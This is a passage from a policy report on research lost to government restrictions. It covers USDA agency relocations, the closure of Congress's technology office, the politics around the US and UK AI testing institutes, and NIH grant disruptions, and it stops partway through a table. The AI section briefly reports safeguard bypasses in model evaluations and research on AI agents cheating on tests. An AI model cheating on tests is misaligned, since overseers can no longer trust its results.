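In July 2025 the department announced a much larger relocation. Over half of its 4,600 staff in and around Washington would have to move to offices elsewhere in the country, as Douglas (2026) reported in *US farm agency staff warn trade, research, aid programs at risk*. USDA (2026) said that ERS and NIFA would move some of their remaining Washington posts to Kansas City, along with posts that had "sprawled across the country" since 2019. This would undo the remote work that had helped the department rebuild. The department also planned to close its research centre in Beltsville, Maryland, and move the research to other laboratories, arguing that many of the centre's 400 or more buildings were outdated or underused.

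The new plan repeated the main weakness of the first. In November 2026, GAO's *Department of Agriculture* reported that the department had not answered requests for any analysis behind the decision. *Judge Stops USDA's Radical Restructuring, For Now* (Gardner, 2026) reported that Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins had publicly said the plan involved no layoffs, but that an internal plan included a 23% cut to the workforce.

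In a June 2026 union survey of the department's Foreign Agricultural Service, 3.8% of employees said they would move to Kansas City, and more than 71% said they would leave the agency. The resignations of 2019 make these answers believable, although the union had an interest in the result and people do not always do what they say they will.

Even before the new moves, NIFA's workforce shrank by 41% between December 2024 and March 2026, the largest fall at any USDA agency. The department as a whole shrank by 20%. Most of NIFA's loss probably came from the Trump administration's wider effort to reduce the federal workforce. The agency had already spent three years replacing its staff and now had to do so again.

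Unions sued in July 2026, and in October a federal judge, Vince Chhabria, halted the plan. His order stopped the department from moving about 2,600 employees (Heckman, *A judge just put USDA's employee relocation plans on ice*, 2026). According to *Judge Halts USDA Reorganization* (The Farmer's Exchange, 2026), he based the order on the 2026 spending law, which barred the department from shifting money to the reorganisation unless congressional committees approved. He agreed with both sides that giving committees this power was unconstitutional, but ruled that the bar still applied.

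A similar dispute arose over the 2019 move. According to the Congressional Research Service, which analyzes policy for Congress, the department argued that it did not need the committees' approval because the requirement was unconstitutional, and its inspector general replied that this contradicted the department's earlier positions. The department went ahead with the move.

The restriction that Chhabria relied on expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews it. In November he refused to lift the order, and Heckman's *USDA asks court to clarify stay on employee relocations* (2026) reported on 4 December that the department had asked the court to clarify it. The department had not completed the moves when the order came, so their effect on research is still unknown.

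### The Office of Technology Assessment

When Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), it left no institution that could hire replacements and rebuild, as a relocated agency can.

Congress created OTA so it would not have to rely on the president's departments for technical advice. A board of six Democrats and six Republicans, half from each chamber, oversaw its work. By 1995 it had about 140 permanent staff and a budget of about $22 million a year. A typical assessment took a year or more and drew on a panel of outside experts. It set out options for Congress and their likely consequences, but did not recommend one.

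Republicans won both chambers of Congress in November 1994 after promising to cut government spending, and they wanted to show that they would start with Congress itself. The Senate Republican Policy Committee argued that the Congressional Research Service could probably take over many of the duties of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), according to *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*. Critics also complained that OTA's assessments often arrived too late to influence a vote. Some conservatives still resented OTA for doubting in the 1980s that President Ronald Reagan's planned missile shield would work. But Congress was also cutting its other support staff, which suggests that saving money mattered more than any one report.

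OTA closed on 29 September 1995. Congress could still use its past reports, which survived in university archives, but could no longer get the same kind of analysis on new questions. *The OTA Legacy*, the office's own account of its work, describes its analysis as deeper and more technical than that of the two agencies that remained. The Congressional Research Service gave members quick information on subjects before Congress, and GAO mainly evaluated existing programmes.

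Neither agency had spare staff to take over this work. R Street's *Rebuilding a Technology Assessment Office in Congress* (2018) reports that since 1985 Congress had cut the Congressional Research Service by 29% and GAO by 41%, and that House committees had half as many employees. Some of these cuts came before OTA closed, but Bipartisan Policy Center's *Congress Needs the Office of Technology Assessment* notes that 24 years after the closure, both agencies were still smaller than when OTA existed.

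No one has measured how closing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) affected legislation. Its supporters point to hearings on subjects such as social media and AI at which members of Congress showed that they did not understand the technology. Those members needed advice, but OTA might not have met that need, since members were always free to ignore its reports.

### Attempts to revive it

Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could restore the office just by funding it. The Congressional Research Service's *Technology Assessment in Congress* describes bills that members introduced in 2003 and 2004 to restore OTA or create a similar body, none of which became law. In 2019 the House approved $6 million to restart OTA, but the final spending law did not include the money.

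Meanwhile, Congress had asked GAO to try doing technology assessments itself. GAO carried out several pilots from 2002, which made it harder to argue for a separate office. When Congress ordered the National Academy of Public Administration to study the scientific advice available to lawmakers, the academy did not evaluate reviving OTA because Congress was already building up GAO. The academy recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and adding a science adviser's office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020).

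In January 2019 GAO set up a permanent team for Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics, which grew to more than 100 people within a few years. It publishes assessments of new technologies that include policy options, as OTA's did. GAO also has legal power to obtain information from federal agencies. Because it is a large organisation with many other duties, Congress could not easily abolish it to get rid of one unwelcome team.

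But the team has replaced less of OTA than its size suggests, because its staff also audit federal science programmes. It also has no bipartisan board to choose its subjects and defend its conclusions. Harvard Ash Center's *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2024) discusses a separate successor, the Technology Assessment Service, which Congress has not created. The GAO team has restored regular technology assessment, but it had to develop most of its expertise itself because OTA's staff had dispersed more than two decades earlier.

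## Government research on AI risk in the United States and Britain

In November 2023 the United States and Britain each announced a government institute to test the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. The American institute has been renamed twice and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The British one, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is part of the government's science and technology department.

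No law bars the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or Britain's AI Security Institute from studying AI risk, and both still do. But the Trump administration has changed CAISI's mission and vocabulary, removed a director after four days and, in June 2026, reportedly ordered a halt to its public reports. CAISI was publishing again by July, but it has publicly assessed only Chinese models since then. It is still unknown whether these changes have reduced public knowledge of AI risk.

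### What government testers can do

People outside an AI company usually have to test the version released to the public. When that version refuses to help with a cyberattack, they cannot tell whether the model lacks the skill or its safeguards are blocking it. CAISI's agreements with companies remove this obstacle. According to slides that NIST (2026) prepared for an advisory committee, the agreements provide access to models before and after release, allow confidential exchange of results, and waive the usual terms of service so that staff can try to break a model's safeguards.

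Companies also give some private testers early access to their models, so governments' clearer advantage is secret knowledge. A weapons agency cannot tell a company which step in making a nerve agent most amateurs fail at, but it can help government testers decide what to ask a model. CAISI itself leads only unclassified evaluations, but it chairs a taskforce that includes the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, and the departments of defence, energy and homeland security.

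Both bodies also develop methods for measuring what models can do. In July 2026 they jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published the results a week after the model's release. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, which a member of the public could not have done.

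In another test, the models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web page code in Chrome. The best American models used about 20 of the flaws to run arbitrary code on the target, while Kimi K3 did so with none.

The testers compare models given different tests by placing them on a single scale, where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. Kimi K3's place on this scale is uncertain because it depends on one set of tasks. On the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network had no defenders, so success there does not mean that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

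Testers need to know how others ran a test to repeat it or judge its result. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) therefore drafts general guidance, such as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, on which it took public comments until March 2026. It has also published research on how AI agents cheat on tests.

### From safety institute to standards centre

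President Joe Biden's administration founded CAISI under its original name, the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release. By the end of that year, it had tested an unreleased model jointly with the British institute and helped host the first meeting of an international network of similar bodies, according to NIST's list of the institute's announcements.

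When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, he immediately revoked the executive order that had given the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), much of its work. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February. That month Axios reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 recent hires, on whom the institute depended heavily because it was little more than a year old. NIST ultimately dismissed about 70 people in early March. Both figures are for NIST as a whole, not the institute. The administration was dismissing new employees across the government, so these cuts are not evidence of hostility to research on AI risk.

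That March, according to the magazine Wired, NIST rewrote the agreement for members of the institute's research consortium. It removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and asked them to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". A year later the consortium had more than 290 member organisations. No one has shown that any of them dropped a project because of the new terms, though a member that wanted to stay on good terms with the government could easily have decided to do so.

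In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (quoted in MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

The mission statement partly supports Carson. The current version, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, still tells the centre to make voluntary testing agreements with companies and to evaluate AI abilities that threaten national security. But it focuses on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", which leaves less room for work on bias, misinformation or dangers that nobody has yet demonstrated. In July 2025 the administration's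 AI Action Plan also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity from its general guide to managing AI risk.

The mission statement also requires the centre to promote American AI by defending it against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and helping to secure American dominance of international standards. If the centre published a finding that an American model was dangerous, those governments could use it to argue for stricter rules. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict between promoting nuclear power and studying its dangers. CAISI's conflict is milder because it does not regulate anyone, but it has the same reason to be cautious about reporting dangers.

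### Two directors and a deleted web page

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns had been a researcher at Anthropic. Earlier that year the administration had designated the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, attributes the dismissal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. If so, the dismissal was political but unrelated to the centre's findings.

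Chris Fall replaced Burns and resigned in July. In a letter to Lutnick, Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote at one point that Fall resigned and at another that the White House reportedly ousted both him and Burns. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head while still running the rest of the agency. In early November the centre still had no permanent director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report.

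The centre made testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI in May 2026. The same month, the Commerce Department removed a section about the agreements from its website without explanation, which does not necessarily mean that they ended. Two people familiar with the centre told Transformer that it was continuing its testing and research as before. Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher who had joined under Biden, was still its head of AI safety.

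The centre could study AI risk, but nobody was required to heed its findings, and it had little influence on the government's main decisions about AI. When the administration used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, the centre had apparently tested the technology only days earlier, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on what it could do. But according to Transformer, the outcome depended mainly on a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

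### The halt in public reports

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It directed the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cyberdefence agency to develop a classified process for testing models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers. The order also called for companies to voluntarily let the government examine new models up to 30 days before a wider release.

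A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the Journal's article, which relied on unnamed sources. The centre was to keep testing models and sharing its results inside the government. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

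Members of both parties objected. In a letter published on 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that its reports on Chinese models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe products. In his letter of 13 August, Khanna asked why officials had blocked the reports, although he also quoted the centre's July assessment of Kimi K3.

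The centre resumed publishing within about six weeks of the reported order. The table lists the centre's main publications since then, based on NIST's announcements.

| Date in 2026 | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| July | Assessment of GLM-5.2 | Chinese model |
| 23 July | Cyber assessment of Kimi K3, with UK AISI | Chinese model |
| 17 September | Cyber assessment of GLM-5.3 | Chinese model |
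| October or November | Practices for handling incidents during AI training and testing | Methods |
| 24 November | Draft guidance on measuring "uplift" | Methods |

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is open for comment until 22 February 2027. Uplift is the extra ability a person gains from using AI, for example when trying to make a weapon. It is one of the most important quantities in research on AI risk, because a model that only repeats what a library already offers adds little danger.

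ABC News was therefore too sweeping when it reported on 8 November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". That claim fits assessments of American models much better. But NIST's list shows no full assessment of any American model since the joint test with Britain in late 2024, so the gap began before the June order. American models still appear as a comparison in assessments of Chinese models, and the Kimi K3 report shows that the best American models are more capable of cyberattack than Kimi K3.

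The gap may reflect political protection of American companies, but it could also result from how the centre gets access to models. Anyone can download and test an open-weight model, one whose developer has released the numbers that make it work, and leading Chinese companies often release their models this way. The centre tests unreleased American models under agreements that provide for confidential sharing of results, so it might need a company's permission as well as the government's to publish them.

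Khanna complained more narrowly that the centre had reportedly stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. The AI Action Plan had directed the centre to study these subjects and to publish "as appropriate". Its earlier work on the Chinese company DeepSeek had covered how far DeepSeek's models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's positions. The Kimi K3 report covers only cyberattack. According to the report, the way the testers had to run the model limited them to a selection of cyber tests. No comparable explanation is known for the other reports.

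Security may justify withholding some results, such as a detailed account of how a model helped to design a pathogen, which could help others do the same. But the centre's choices about what to publish do not fit this reasoning. It released detailed scores on hacking, where secrecy might matter, while results on propaganda, which would help no attacker, reportedly disappeared.

The new testing system is less open than the centre. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finalised its voluntary testing framework in August but did not release it. The Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for the records and reached an agreement with the government in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House cyber office later declined to hand over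 key documents. Outsiders therefore cannot check which tests the government asks companies to accept, or what happens when a model does badly.

The assessment of GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (known abroad as Z.ai), illustrates why public results matter. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against protected models from Anthropic, where the researchers work. Anthropic benefits if customers distrust Zhipu, a competitor. Twelve days earlier, the centre had published its own finding that GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model at cyberattack. Readers could therefore check Anthropic's account of the model's abilities against one from a body that sells no models.

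### The order to say "super intelligence"

In autumn 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI. The centre then took its present name. By 30 September NIST had retitled its general page on AI, first published in 2017, *Super intelligence*. Dinner's *We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself* (2026) uses internal documents and recordings of meetings to describe how the order affected NASA. Senior officials there pressed staff to change communications and computer systems quickly, and some employees were concerned.

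NIST has continued the research in the new vocabulary. In early November it published *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a May meeting where more than 400 people discussed how to respond when AI systems malfunction or come under attack. A week later NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of ways to attack and defend AI agents.

The main harm so far is probably confusion. AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed human ability in almost every field. A government paper on the risks of "SI" could now be about such a system or an ordinary chatbot.

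The change will also make the research harder to track. The centre's guidance on benchmarks is numbered AI 800-2, while the draft on uplift is SP 2400-801. A count of NIST documents with "AI" in the title would fall sharply in late 2026 even if the agency were publishing more. The same thing happened to minority health research at the NIH, where projects dropped out of a spending category after staff edited their summaries.

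### Closer to the White House

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information on 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs the president's science and technology office. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made the move necessary. Six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, Lutnick had reportedly invited Cairncross and Kratsios to help manage the centre.

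The Associated Press's November report describes a looser arrangement. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. It is not clear whether anyone has formally changed jobs.

Critics fear that officials who answer to the president's advisers will alter or soften findings to suit the technology industry. They have a specific reason to worry about Cairncross, who was reportedly one of the people who told the centre to stop publishing. No one has produced an example of an altered finding, but this is only weak reassurance because such evidence can take years to emerge. The Atomic Energy Commission's unwelcome estimates of reactor accidents, for example, stayed out of public view for eight years.

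Others expect the move to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The Mythos episode supports their view, because the centre had expertise then but little access to the people making the decision. Supporters can also cite its continuing evaluations and new guidance as proof that its core work has continued under three names and two presidents. The record shows that the centre kept much of its research capacity, but not that its staff are free to report what they find.

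Both expectations could be correct. An official who works near the president's advisers may have more say over whether a dangerous model goes on sale but less freedom to explain the decision to the public.

### Budgets and staff

For the 2026 financial year Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion, including up to $10 million for the centre. ABC News reports that the centre's amount is about an eighth of the British institute's budget, while Transformer reports that the British budget is almost six times the American one. They differ because Transformer includes a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, which raised the centre's money to about $15 million a year. Both comparisons imply a British budget of $80–90 million, which is consistent with the £66 million a year that UK AISI has given as its own funding.

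The loan covered only 2025 and 2026, so the centre would lose about a third of its money in 2027 without an increase. The administration has asked for one, and its 2027 budget request includes $27 million for the centre, partly for faster testing of new models, according to the Washington think tank IFP. IFP estimates that the centre needs at least $84 million to do all the work set out for it in the AI Action Plan. The request is hard to reconcile with a plan to close the centre. It also came before the reported order on publication and the plan to move officials to the White House, so it cannot count as a benefit of either.

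Staff numbers are less certain. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many people as the centre. ABC News mentions departures from the centre but does not say how many. Without yearly figures, it is impossible to tell whether the losses of 2025 exceeded normal turnover or whether new staff have replaced those who left. The number of people who left the relocated farm research agencies is known only because Congress's auditors counted them.

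A small team can lose much of its ability when a few people leave. CAISI needs staff who understand both how AI models work and how attackers operate, and AI companies pay such people far more than the government can. IFP calculates that most of the centre's technical staff should earn about $195,000, the top of the normal federal pay scale, and that senior researchers would need more. A director's removal after four days may also discourage applicants, especially those who have worked at a company the administration dislikes, though no survey has tested this.

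### The British institute

Britain also dropped "safety" from its institute's name, four months before the United States did. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with freedom of speech. It also created a team with the interior ministry to study criminal uses of AI, including producing child abuse images.

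Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and its later output largely supports his claim. In July 2025 it announced a £15 million fund for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. That December its first *Frontier AI Trends Report* covered the possible loss of human control over AI and people's emotional reliance on chatbots, as well as weapons and hacking. The report found that models could complete half of a set of beginner-level cyber tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024.

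The UK AISI has continued to publish in 2026. In an analysis of open-weight models, it found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, was about as good at short cyber tasks as an American model from February and about as good at longer attacks as one from November 2025. This is a gap of four to seven months. For models released between January and September 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months.

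NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also found the model's cyber ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the same American model from February. The agreement makes the result more credible, though the two bodies share research and may overlook the same things.

UK AISI is formally no more independent of politicians than CAISI. It belongs to a ministry and cannot regulate companies. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 the government chose a former official of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, as the institute's interim director. Transformer describes these ties as a source of influence. They suggest that closeness to a head of government need not silence a research body. But there are no reports that the British government has told the institute to stop publishing, so the ties have not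 been tested in the same way.

Events in Washington have also affected cooperation less than they might have. The Kimi K3 assessment appeared under both bodies' names six weeks after the reported order to the American centre. The international network that the two countries helped found still exists, although its name now refers to the "measurement, evaluation, and science" of advanced AI and no longer to safety.

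### Lost knowledge

The directors' departures and the centre's budget are well documented. The account of the order to stop publishing comes from unnamed sources, and the administration has not publicly explained the order. Outsiders cannot tell whether it deprived the public of knowledge about AI risk, because they do not know what reports the centre might otherwise have written or released.

The public has recently learned more about weaknesses in American AI models from the British institute than from the American centre. Transformer notes that the documents published with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute but none found by the American centre. The centre may have found nothing, or the companies may have kept its findings confidential. It also had less than a third as many staff as the British institute.

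Researchers could eventually compare the two bodies' output before and after June 2026, using Britain as the unrestricted case, but the comparison would be weak. Each body publishes only a few assessments a year, and some are joint. British researchers also depend on American companies for early access, so pressure from Washington on those companies could affect both bodies' output.

Public reports would show only part of what the government has learned. With the NSA's resources, the classified tests that Trump ordered in June may be producing better knowledge of AI-assisted cyberattacks than the centre ever had. The government would then know more about the danger, but the hospitals, software companies and local authorities that have to defend themselves would know only what the NSA's director decided to share.

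## What was lost in each case and how long recovery took

The table compares the seven cases, with separate rows for the relocated farm research agencies and the closed Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). Each recovery time is listed with what recovered. A blank cell means nobody has measured a recovery.

| Case | Restriction | Years in force | Main loss | What survived | Recovery time | Strength of evidence |
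|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet genetics | Ban, dismissals, arrests | From 1948 to between 1955 and 1964 | Teachers, laboratories, living stocks | Some plant breeding; refuges in physics institutes | General teaching: 16 years or more from the ban | Strong for serious harm, weak for its size |
| US gun-injury research | Funding rider and loss of CDC money | Rider since 1996; little CDC money until 2020 | Steady grants, national data | Work with NIH, Justice Department and private money | Share of publications: about 18 years from the rider | Moderate for a halt in growth, weak for its cause |
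| Canadian federal scientists | Approval before interviews | 2007–2015 | Timely public access to experts | Research and journal papers | | Strong that it happened, weak on how often |
| US stem cell research | Limit on federal funding | 2001–2009 | Over half of expected output in 2002–2003 | Work on approved lines or with other money | Publications: about 6 years from the rule | Strongest, with a comparison field |
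| Radiation risk at the AEC | Withheld study, removed staff, ended contract | Study withheld 1965–1973 | Public knowledge of accident damage; trust | Workers' dose records | | Strong documents, no measure of lost research |
| ERS and NIFA | Relocation | 2019 | Experienced staff | Reports required by law | Headcount: under 3 years | Good staff counts, no comparison agency |
| OTA | Closure | Since 1995 | The whole office | Past reports | Permanent team for part of the work: 24 years | Firm dates, unmeasured effect on laws |
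| US AI testing centre | New mission, removed director, reported halt to public reports | Since 2025; halt in June 2026 | Possibly findings on American models | Testing, research on methods | Next public report: about 6 weeks | Weak, with unnamed sources for the halt |

These recovery times cannot be ranked, because each is based on a different measure. Most are also counted from the start of the restriction, because gun and stem cell research had largely regained their output before the government restored their funding. The yearly rates that Chien and colleagues estimated imply that gun research returned to its 1996 share of publications in about 2014, six years before the CDC received new money for the field. Whether a field counts as recovered can also depend on the measure. The two farm agencies regained their headcount within three years, but by then few of their staff had long experience.

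### People and equipment

In *Bombs, brains, and science*, Waldinger (2016) used the Nazi dismissals of scientists and the Allied bombing that later destroyed university buildings to compare how much scientists and laboratories matter to research. An ordinary comparison of universities cannot separate the two, because universities with good scientists also tend to have good laboratories. Some science departments in Germany and Austria lost many people, while others lost mainly buildings. Neither the dismissals nor the bombing was a response to how well a department's research was going, so the later differences in output are likely to reflect the losses themselves.

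A department that lost 10% of its scientists saw its output fall by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run, four times the drop from losing 10% of its buildings and equipment (0.05). If departments' output followed a bell curve, a department in the middle of the ranking would fall to about the 42nd percentile after losing the scientists and to about the 48th after losing the buildings and equipment.

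Bombed departments recovered in the long run, but departments that had lost scientists did not. Waldinger found that losing star scientists did much more harm than losing others, because stars attract other successful scientists. A department that loses its best chemist also loses the people who would have come to work with that chemist, and those they would have attracted in turn.

The design has limits. Dismissals fell hardest on departments that had been willing to hire Jewish scientists, and those departments may have differed from others in ways that affected their later work. The results also measure the departments' losses, which were larger than the loss to science as a whole because many dismissed scientists continued their research abroad.

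Waldinger's finding that equipment matters less than people also applies only to things that money can replace. Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2026), in *The returns to physical capital*, interpret the finding in light of the fact that universities can readily buy replacements for basic equipment and ordinary laboratory space. But no one sells a replacement for a mutant strain that Soviet geneticists had bred for years, or for half a century of measurements from an Ontario lake.

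Early evidence from the war in Ukraine agrees with the finding. In *War and Science in Ukraine*, Ganguli and Waldinger (2023) concluded that the loss of people was the main cause of the fall in Ukrainian research output since the war began. They recommended that reconstruction concentrate on keeping scientists in research and helping those who left come back. Waldinger worked on both studies, so this support is not fully independent, and in 2023 it was too early to observe any recovery.

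These results suggest that dismissing or dispersing a team does more lasting damage than refusing it new instruments for the same number of years.

### Short interruptions

Even a short restriction can drive people away. NIH grants run for a few years before a laboratory must apply to renew them, and even a successful renewal can arrive late. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied what happens to laboratory staff when a renewal is late. They linked universities' spending records to tax and earnings data, which let them follow people who left. They used a difference-in-differences design to compare staff whose funding was interrupted with staff whose funding continued.

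In laboratories that relied on a single R01, the NIH's standard grant for an independent project, a funding gap of more than 30 days made staff members 40% more likely to no longer be working in the United States. The increase was 3 percentage points, which implies a rise from about 7.5% to 10.5%. Trainees were affected most, and about half of the people whom the gaps pushed out of American jobs appear to have left the country permanently.

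Laboratories with several grants showed no such effect, presumably because they could pay people from another grant while they waited. Longer gaps did no more harm than shorter ones. That pattern makes sense if people leave when a laboratory cannot promise next month's salary, even if the money comes soon after.

The study has two weaknesses. Late renewals may be more common in laboratories that were already struggling, whose staff had other reasons to leave. Someone who stops working in the United States may also continue in science elsewhere, so the loss to the country is larger than the loss to the field.

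### The NIH disruptions of 2025–2026

Since early 2025, American biomedical research has been interrupted on a much larger scale. Oliveira, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How the 2025 NIH grant terminations varied by researchers' demographic groups*, counted 2,291 grants that the NIH terminated between late February and late August 2025, and another 1,534 that it froze. The terminated grants were worth $5.08 billion, of which $2.45 billion was unspent.

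Dollar totals are a poor measure of who lost support. Doctoral students held 279 of the terminated grants, or 12%, but only about 0.3% of the cancelled money. Full professors held 46% of the grants and about 70% of the money. The totals therefore barely reflect the loss of a student's grant, although the field may lose a researcher for decades if that student leaves.

Oliveira and colleagues conclude that the terminations disproportionately affected early-career researchers. Their data do not establish this, because they did not compare the terminated grants with all the grants the NIH was funding. They also did not measure what happened to anyone's career.

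Many researchers later recovered some or all of their funding. In the news site Stat's survey of nearly 1,000 NIH grantees, 35% said all their funding had returned after initial cuts, 26% said some had, and 27% said none had (Healthcare Brew, *A year into funding cuts, where do NIH researchers stand?*, 2026).

The slowdown in new NIH awards also affected people whose grants the agency had left unchanged. *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), a report by the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), gives the totals by financial year (October to September).

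| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All grants to outside researchers | About 64,000 | Just under 58,500 | About 56,600 |
| New and competing grants, compared with 2024 | | −19% | −2% |

The NIH spent its whole grants budget in both 2025 and 2026, so a smaller budget does not explain the fall. One cause was that late in 2025 the agency paid for many projects in full at the start, instead of one year at a time as it usually does. For example, if the agency has $100 million for new grants and each grant costs $500,000 a year for four years, it can start 200 projects by paying one year at a time. It can start only 50 by paying for all four years at once, though it will owe nothing on them later.

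AONL's *NIH research funding grant success rates fall in 2025* reported that the number of researchers who won R01 grants fell 24%, from 7,720 in 2024 to 5,885 in 2025. The success rate dropped from 26% to 19% for people who had earned their degree within the previous ten years and from 27% to 20% for established investigators, partly because more people applied. According to AAU, an association of research universities, 17% of all applicants for research grants succeeded in 2025, the lowest rate in 30 years.

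Steady total funding can hide a fall in new work. *Critical Shortfall in NIH Support for Medical Physics Research* examined NIH funding for members of the medical physicists' professional association. Their combined funding was about the same in 2025 as in 2024, but only because larger payments to existing projects offset a 51% fall in new and competing awards.

By the end of the 2026 financial year, new awards had nearly recovered. That year the NIH also funded a record 1,648 early-stage investigators through R01s and equivalent grants, 25% above the ten-year average (NIH, 2026). This is good evidence that the agency has not shut young scientists out. The total number of grants stayed 12% below its 2024 level, but that gap exaggerates the loss, because projects that the NIH paid for in full in 2025 needed no new award in 2026.

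The yearly total does not show when the awards were made, however. A government shutdown lasted for the first six weeks of the 2026 financial year, and by the end of March the NIH had made 54% fewer competitive awards than at the same point in 2024. A laboratory whose grant ran out that winter could have waited months for a renewal, and the annual count would not show the delay. Tham and colleagues' results suggest that some of its staff would have left before the renewal arrived, particularly if the laboratory had no other grant.

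The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that university administrators had been watching the numbers anxiously as they decided how many people to hire and admit. Some laboratories shrank as people left and nobody replaced them. Andrew Nixon, a spokesman for the Department of Health and Human Services, told the newspaper that paying for grants in advance would give researchers, "especially those who are younger", more stability. That may be true for those who win grants, but counts of grants will not include the students whom universities did not admit in 2026, and the resulting shortage of independent researchers will not appear until the 2030s.

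So far, the evidence on careers is mainly what people say they will do. In *Federal Policy Changes and Career Stability Among NIH K-Award Recipients*, 52% of 1,904 early-career researchers said in spring 2025 that they were somewhat less likely to continue doing research than a year before, and 18% said they were much less likely. The odds of answering "much less likely" were about 2.6 times as high for postdoctoral researchers as for associate professors, which fits the finding that funding gaps harm trainees most. Only 34% of those who received the survey replied, and worried people had more reason to reply. If none of the nonrespondents were much less likely to continue, the share would fall from 18% of respondents to about 6% of everyone invited.

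ITIF, a technology policy think tank, cites a survey in which 13% of NIH-funded researchers said their laboratories had already lost people to other countries. Immigration policy changed at the same time as funding, so the figure doesn't measure how many left because of the funding changes.

### A model of lost expertise

None of these data cover enough years to show how a field rebuilds. A simple model with invented numbers can show which quantities matter, but it doesn't describe any real field.

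Suppose that a field has 20 experienced researchers, that 10% of them leave each year, and that a ban stops anyone from entering. After 15 years the field has

20 × 0.9^15 ≈ 4.1

researchers. The government then lifts the ban, and three trainees start each year. Each needs six years to become independent, so at first the number of experienced researchers goes on falling:

4.1 × 0.9^6 ≈ 2.2

From the seventh year, three newly independent researchers join annually while 10% of the existing ones still leave:

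next year's number = 0.9 × this year's number + 3

The seventh year therefore ends with 0.9 × 2.2 + 3, or about 5.0 researchers. The table repeats this calculation until the field has 20 researchers again. The last column changes only the assumed length of the ban.

| Years after reopening | Experienced researchers after a 15-year ban | Experienced researchers after a 5-year ban |
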